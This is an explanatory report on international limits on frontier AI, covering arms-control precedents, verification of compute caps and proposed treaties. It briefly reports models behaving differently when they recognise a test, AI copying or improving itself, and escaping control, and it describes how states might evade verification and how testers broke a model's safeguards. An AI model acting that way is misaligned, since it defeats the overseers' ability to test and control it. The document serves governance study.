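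The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but unlike the biological treaty it includes a system for verifying compliance. Its 193 members must declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories, destroy the weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the about 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

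A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice and that the state may not refuse. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

Mahley argued that this model works for chemistry because, although many chemicals used in weapons also have commercial uses, companies can produce them profitably in only a limited number of plants. The chemicals are poisonous and corrosive, so those plants need recognisable equipment. Inspectors can therefore visit declared plants regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any biological laboratory of some size could be converted to weapons work.

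Inspections have not prevented every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later used sarin and chlorine, according to investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the organisation's joint investigation with the UN, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2018, a year after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, attackers used a Soviet-developed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

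Still, investigators took months or a few years, rather than fifteen, to establish what had happened in Syria. Getting governments to punish a violator with a powerful ally was harder.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

Vaynman and Volpe offer a more general explanation of why states can control some dual-use technologies and not others. They examined whether outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 weapons technologies from their civilian ones, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each technology.

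Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. But if the technology is also widely used, such access is dangerous because inspectors may learn about many other weapons and products. An agreement is therefore hardest when both conditions hold, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

| Technology | Do military and civilian uses look different? | How widely is it used? | Result |
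|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Several treaties |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Many uses | Limits that states checked through their own intelligence |
| Nuclear technology | No | Few uses | A treaty with close inspection |
| Chemical technology | No | Few military uses, many civilian ones | A treaty with inspections that protect trade secrets |
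| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Many uses | A ban without verification |
| AI, as a forecast | No | Many uses | No effective limits on military AI |

Peaceful and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because a state can follow a peaceful path until it is close to a weapon. But nuclear facilities are mostly isolated and have few uses, so an inspector who sees everything in one learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they also thought inspections could help by convincing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

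Biotechnology is not isolated in this way. Dangerous germs are microscopic and have peaceful uses, and medicine, farming and industry all depend on the equipment and skills used to make biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone, including biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons. Biotechnology is the only one of the five for which states concluded an arms control treaty.

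Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the same category. Inspectors would probably have to read a system's code to tell whether it is military, and a government that let them might reveal how its other weapons or its companies' products work. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider the obstacles to controlling military AI insurmountable and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage has occurred.

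The history of missiles and satellites gives some reason to doubt that AI's position is permanent, because military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s armies kept their missiles in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the dispute over inspecting civilian launch sites disappeared. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. American and Soviet diplomats tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one.

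The forecast for AI is also less well supported than the rest of the study, because AI was not among the 24 technologies. The forecast concerns agreements that would forbid military AI while allowing civilian AI. If states instead limited the size of all training runs, inspectors would have to measure each run but would not need to know its purpose. The 1963 test ban had this advantage, since it forbade even peaceful nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Governments would give up more by limiting AI, because they would also lose useful civilian models.

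### When scientists restrained themselves

Biologists have sometimes stopped work without waiting for a treaty. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease or cancer. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

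In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

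Asilomar succeeded because its aim was modest. The pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones depended on public money that officials could withhold. The biotechnology industry barely existed. The organisers also left weapons off the agenda, and Biopreparat later used the same genetic techniques to develop them.

Later pauses dealt with research that makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious.

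| Pause | What prompted it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013, by 39 influenza researchers | Two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets | The researchers decided that governments had had time to review the risks and write rules |
| October 2014 to December 2017, on US funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Accidents at American government laboratories | A new system for reviewing proposals before funding them |
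| From May 2025, on US funding for dangerous research of this kind | An executive order by President Trump | Meant to last until a stricter policy replaced it |

These pauses gave officials time to write safety rules but did not settle whether the research was worth the risk. The American funding pauses also did not apply to privately funded work or most research abroad.

Klyman and Piliero suggest applying similar standards to AI, which would require a company to assess a risky model in a secure facility before deploying it. Governments have little control over AI through funding, because the leading AI companies do not depend on research grants. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, but they did not suspend any work.

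A more recent example from biology may be more useful. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might evade immune systems. Some of the scientists had been working towards making such bacteria. Nobody could make them yet and no company's revenue depended on them, so little would be lost by stopping. This is a reason to agree on limits to AI abilities that no developer has yet achieved or sold.

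### Is AI more like biology or nuclear technology?

The best argument for comparing AI to biological weapons rather than to bombs is that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, much as anyone who has a sample of a bacterium can grow more. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it on a little more data. Inspectors could not visit everyone who runs an open-weight model.

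The best argument for comparing AI to nuclear technology concerns training. Training a frontier model still takes a data centre that can use as much electricity as a city and is visible to satellites. Mahley thought inspections suited chemistry because a limited number of plants did the relevant work and had recognisable equipment, and at present that is also true of frontier training. A data centre of that size would be much harder to hide than an anthrax line in a Soviet vaccine factory, although it would not be much harder to hide what its operators were doing inside.

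AI is therefore closer to nuclear technology while a model is being trained and to biology after the model is released. The resemblance to nuclear technology may not last. Vaynman and Volpe classify biological weapons technology before 1953 as a niche field, which spread through the economy only after the revolution in molecular biology. If better algorithms let small companies train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, AI development could spread in the same way, probably much faster.

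Both comparisons may also be too optimistic about what governments want. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* finds that states most often give up weapons that are not especially valuable to them, which is why they have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, when the United States already had a nuclear deterrent and little military need for them. Neither the American nor the Chinese government sees advanced AI as having so little value. They would probably accept limits on building an uncontrollable system only if they saw it as a danger to themselves rather than as a weapon they were giving up.

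## Could compliance with limits on AI be verified?

Governments could verify some limits on AI today, but only by letting foreign inspectors work inside their data centres. Inspectors could confirm that a known data centre was not carrying out a very large training run. But no government has a reliable way to find small hidden clusters of chips, and most of the equipment for checking a data centre without learning its owner's secrets does not exist yet.

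An agreement could require checks on where advanced chips are, how much computing a training run uses, what the chips are doing and what researchers are working on. Most proposals start with the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Chips are also physical objects, which makes them easier to track than algorithms that anyone can copy.

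### How long a forbidden training run would take

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so:

time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

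The table combines this formula with estimates of power use and visibility, mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 16 kW | Nothing distinctive |
| 100 | 9½ months | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
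| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building |

Someone with 10,000 chips could break the limit in a few days but would struggle to hide them. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are easy to hide but would take five years to reach the limit. The draft agreement would therefore ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings. Clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips are the most troublesome, because they could break the limit within weeks or months without standing out.

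Better algorithms shrink this safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, which sixteen H100s could perform in about 67 days.

Newer chips fit more computing power into a smaller building. Counting each chip as several H100s keeps the limit on cluster size consistent, but it does not make the building easier to find.

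Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, could also get around a limit on cluster size. A hundred sites with sixteen H100s each could perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days, or 36 days if slow connections left the chips idle half the time. Partly for this reason, the draft agreement also restricts research on algorithms and on training methods that would make violations harder to detect.

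### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a registered data centre. They could then return to count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them.

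A rival could use such a register to learn how much computing power a country had and where to attack it. The register could also fail if chips disappeared in transit or a factory under-reported its output. Companies already keep sales records and governments analyse trade data, but no international register exists.

Remote location checks could replace some visits. A server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Several servers can narrow down the area without revealing the exact building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting the key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted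 it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Parts of this technology already work. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on H100s, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Google was tracking its own AI chips. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade association called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster says its representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

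Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to its annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be a location signal or "periodic" audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that audits should come at random or at very short notice, since a company that expects inspectors can move its chips first. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip export bills that committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act covers only chips outside the United States, so it would give China no information about American data centres.

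Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. A thousand such chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a month.

Satellites can help find data centres without the other country's permission, but they reveal little beyond a building's size, cooling and construction. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records can reveal a building that draws the same power day and night, as data centres do, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories show the same pattern. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to see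 the records.

A government that concealed a data centre would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. Their 10 MW detection limit is based on a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

### Measuring a training run

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can calculate the most computing it could have done. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, ten times the limit. The operator then has to account for this capacity, for example by showing that some chips ran chatbots and others stood idle. If the operator can explain 95% of it, the unexplained 5% is only about half of what a training run would need to reach the limit.

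Over a year, however, the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and an unexplained 1% of those would be enough to break the limit. Inspectors therefore need more accurate accounts for larger data centres and longer periods, much as nuclear inspectors do at large plutonium plants.

They could check the accounts by repeating some of the work:

1. The operator records every job and regularly saves copies of any model in training.
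2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of work at random.
3. A separate cluster that both countries trust repeats the calculations between one saved copy and the next.
4. The cluster reports whether the results match.

If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Inspectors would also have to allow for small differences, because AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice.

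The trusted cluster would handle the developer's code, training data and model weights, so the United States and China would both need to be sure that it reported only whether the results matched and kept no other information. Companies can already repeat their own calculations, but no cluster exists that both countries trust.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors with continuous access to a data centre's chips, cameras and meters could compare its activity with its declarations, or confirm that chips were switched off. This method needs little new technology, but it reveals the most information, and inspectors may still misinterpret a complicated computing job.

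Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a chatbot but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and companies could probably install the system with minor changes to existing equipment. The method would work better for a limit higher than 10²⁴, because one group of 128 H100s could reach that figure in about seven and a half months. Training methods that exchange less data would also make the restriction less effective.

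Sensors outside a chip can also give clues about what it is doing, since training and answering questions use electricity in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 930 ordinary five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200's power use, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and 680 adversarial recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes a harder test, in which training is hidden among jobs declared as serving users. These tests are a good start, but a data centre runs thousands of chips on many jobs at once, and a government trying to cheat would put more effort into disguising its jobs.

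Devices on the network can record more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. Someone still has to interpret the record, and the method does not detect chips outside the declared cluster.

The chips themselves could also provide evidence of how they are used. Some already have security features that let a customer confirm which software is running. In a more ambitious design, a secure processor beside each AI chip would take snapshots of its memory, compare them with the declared job and release only the result. It might also control which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. A government would have to trust everyone who designed and made the hardware, and China would find that hard if the supplier were American.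 Existing security features may also be too weak to resist a determined state.

### Checking what researchers are working on

Limits on chips don't stop people from finding algorithms that need fewer of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether governments could verify a ban on such research. It considers the ban in the context of the draft agreement but leaves open which research would be covered. It examines three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting alone.

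Small experiments are the main obstacle to verification. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which were useful.

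The study lists 28 measures, including a few that help prevent violations rather than detect them. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most useful for detecting secret projects. Whistleblowers would need a secure way to report, protection for their families and a reason to take the risk. One model is an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

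Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal hidden sites that a chip sensor cannot. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. But insiders can lie or stay silent out of loyalty, and foreign inspectors could use interviews to learn trade secrets. AI may also allow secret projects to employ fewer people. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 63% with 100 insiders but only about 10% with ten.

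At declared companies, an AI program could read research code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Inspectors would need to know that the program saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also examine the methods used in approved training runs, because a secret laboratory that found a better algorithm with a few hidden chips might want a large, monitored data centre to exploit it. An unfamiliar method there would be evidence of banned research.

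Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most AI research by itself. After that, a violator would need chips but hardly any human experts. Scher roughly estimates that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher is also uncertain how easy such a ban would be to verify. The measures have a serious drawback, because a government could use the same monitoring to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents.

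### How soon better tools could be ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts to propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is designed to verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. However, a hidden data centre would weaken several layers at once, because inspectors could not attach sensors to chips they had not found.

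Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is therefore below the scale the system was designed for, and a violation just above that limit would be easier to miss.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small data centres. They still expect governments to be able to verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, which move around and contain military secrets.

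Estimates of readiness vary widely among verification methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts many of these methods into those that work now, those that could work soon and those that need more research.

| Method | Readiness | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips, with cameras | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
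| Chip register and location tracking by software | Near term | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| One version of a secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Privacy-preserving checks on data-centre computing | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Meters inside chips that count operations | Need more research; no date | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

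These estimates depend on people doing the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. It recommends building a pilot data centre designed for verification and holding a contest with small clusters, in which teams win prizes for secretly breaking mock agreements or proving that others have. Such a contest would provide better evidence than the present estimates, most of which come from people who design verification systems rather than people who have tried to defeat them.

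### Are existing tools enough for a first agreement?

Scher and colleagues believe their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in November 2025, though they saw no political will to do so. The main reason for optimism, given by Scher and Thiergart, is that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, they can insist that its owner switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar argument about known data centres, but their analysis leaves out politics, law and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

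IFP agrees that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. It considers this a serious drawback because a plan to slow only the most dangerous work could turn into a general pause. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much this drawback matters. Existing tools are better suited to verifying a broad halt in known data centres than a narrow limit that lets most commercial work continue.

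In *Proving the Negative*, an August analysis for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) questions whether better tools would be enough. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of them, but neither has to stop. A joint technical body compares records of chip use with chip inventories and can ask for access if something looks wrong. Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to last would have little reason to take part.

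Even under this modest agreement, demands for stricter checks and fears of spying could reinforce each other. Records of chip use may reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's weak points, so governments limit what they share. That leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and these increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because it can extract secrets from the same data it searches for violations.

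Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make rules credible without exposing secrets. Daley considers this unproven against a hostile state. Both could be right about different limits, because checking the size of a few declared training runs requires much less information than checking everything a data centre does.

Daley also worries that inspectors could discover a forbidden run too late to prevent it, after the developer has trained and copied the model.

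### How much certainty is enough?

No system will catch every violation, so governments need one that catches dangerous violations soon enough to stop them. Detecting a breach and responding to it must together take less than the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to reach the forbidden capability.

Monthly inspections would be too infrequent for a known data centre with 10,000 H100s, which could complete about ten training runs of 10²⁴ operations each between visits. Such a site would need continuous monitoring and a quick way to cut the power. A yearly visit would be enough for an isolated group of sixteen H100s.

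A low limit provides some extra warning time, because a model that crosses it need not be dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷, 100,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to train it. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would need only about eleven days after three years. The length of the warning is uncertain because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take.

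A state could also break out openly by expelling inspectors and using the chips it already has. Other states would know immediately but would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft, which lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more, but those countries would give up most of the benefits of AI.

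Imperfect detection can still deter cheating. In the two-state game described earlier, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% expected to gain 4 by racing while its rival held back. A penalty of 8 would deter it if the chance of being caught were above 50%, while a penalty of 5 would require a chance above 80%. The threat works only if other states can still impose the penalty when they detect the cheating. A state that already had superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, so a 90% chance of detection within a week could deter cheating better than near-certain detection after a year.

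Technical experts can estimate these chances, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. They would reasonably demand a higher chance of detection for a ban meant to prevent human extinction, because one missed project could defeat its purpose, than for an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs, where a missed violation might just take them by surprise.

Verification could start with a testable standard. For example, a system might have to detect an undeclared training run on 1,000 H100s within two weeks in nine out of ten trials. That would leave about two weeks to stop the run before it reached the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

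## What international limits have been proposed, and what would each require?

Proposals for international limits on AI range from a ban on large training runs, backed by military force, to a two- or three-month wait before developers may use a new model to help build its successor. Nearly all depend on the United States and China taking part, and on someone checking what developers do inside their data centres. No government had agreed to any of them by early December 2026.

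### Two proposals from the late 2010s

In 2018 the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and targeted political advertising affected many countries at once, so no country could deal with them alone. Because they doubted that states would give a new body much authority, they proposed starting with an informal forum that would debate policy and write non-binding standards, and might gain firmer powers later. States have since created much of this through the OECD principles and the UN dialogue, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous project.

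A year later, in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green divided AI safety ideas into local solutions, which make one system safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They found far fewer global solutions, which they put into four groups: banning very capable AI, using the first superintelligence to prevent others, letting many AI systems police one another, and merging people with AI. They thought local methods that could spread safely, such as teams of people and AI systems, might be the most promising, but that the best choice depended on unknowns such as the speed of progress.

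Their distinction explains why good safety work at one company is not enough. Even a perfectly safe model in San Francisco would not stop a careless developer elsewhere unless someone used it to police other developers.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. Under its 15 articles, states may not build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance which model could do that, the draft treats any unauthorised work above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

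The coalition is run by an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership. To attract other countries, it lets only members run large groups of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

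The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
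| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but not improve them substantially.

States would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The 16-chip limit may be less safe than the previous section's figures suggest. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which would let 16 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in two years instead of five.

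The draft would also ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, cuts the computation it needs, improves AI chips or helps developers train AI outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because a single discovery can undermine a limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

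### Who could enforce the draft against whom?

A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", even against a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It has to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

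The Executive Council makes its decisions by consensus, including whether to inspect a suspicious site, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, the permanent checks at declared data centres and, as a last resort, the threat of force. The draft would be much more effective against a third country than against either of the two states that run it.

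The same problem affects withdrawal. The agreement has no end date, but a member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A small country under pressure might comply, but a great power that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed to win. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft.

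Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the restrictions only when researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. This could take decades. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept the full agreement soon, so they also describe a gradual path that begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration and exchanges of information.

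### How would a limit end?

Governments may refuse to join an agreement if they can't see how it would end. In a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its aim. Most dealt only with members that wanted to leave early.

Finke then rated seven possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute on how well each tracks the real danger, how easily members could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

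| Condition | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays unless all agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
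| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Relaxing a cap as safety improves would track the danger best, but progress in safety is hard to define. In one example Finke gives, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too early. If the cap were instead relaxed after a period without incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose.

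Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

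The biggest difference between Finke's proposal and the MIRI draft is that, if governments cannot agree, Finke's limits could expire before anyone had shown that it was safe to continue, while the MIRI limits would stay in place. A known end date also gives developers a reason to stockpile chips and prepare to develop AI rapidly once the limits end.

Finke's example also caps computation without banning research on algorithms. Better algorithms would therefore weaken the cap over time, as they would any fixed threshold. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower than today because developers could not test new ideas on large models, but the cap would still have to be lowered regularly to keep capabilities from rising.

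### Inspectors, certificates, red lines and threats

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers used their models. The agency would allow dangerous work under supervision instead of banning it, so it would need a reliable test of whether a project was safe. Scher and colleagues object that no regulator or standards body knows how to align very advanced AI. The agency could still be useful while the models it supervised were too weak to escape control.

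Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues suggested inspecting governments instead of companies in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards. Member countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips to them. Aviation has a similar system, in which airlines from a country whose regulator fails an American safety review cannot add new flights to the United States. Certification avoids sending foreign inspectors into every laboratory, but trade penalties would have little effect on a secret military project that sold nothing. They would also be expensive to use against an economy as large as China's.

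Other proposals would ban particular dangerous AI systems or behaviour. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed, for example, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for governments to agree on such red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments are about to miss. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that October called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

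Red lines address the dangers more directly than a compute limit. But an inspector may not find out that a model can copy itself until the developer has trained it, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A red line against AI improving itself would also need careful wording, because developers already use AI to help build the next generation of AI, and a company could say that a human had approved each step.

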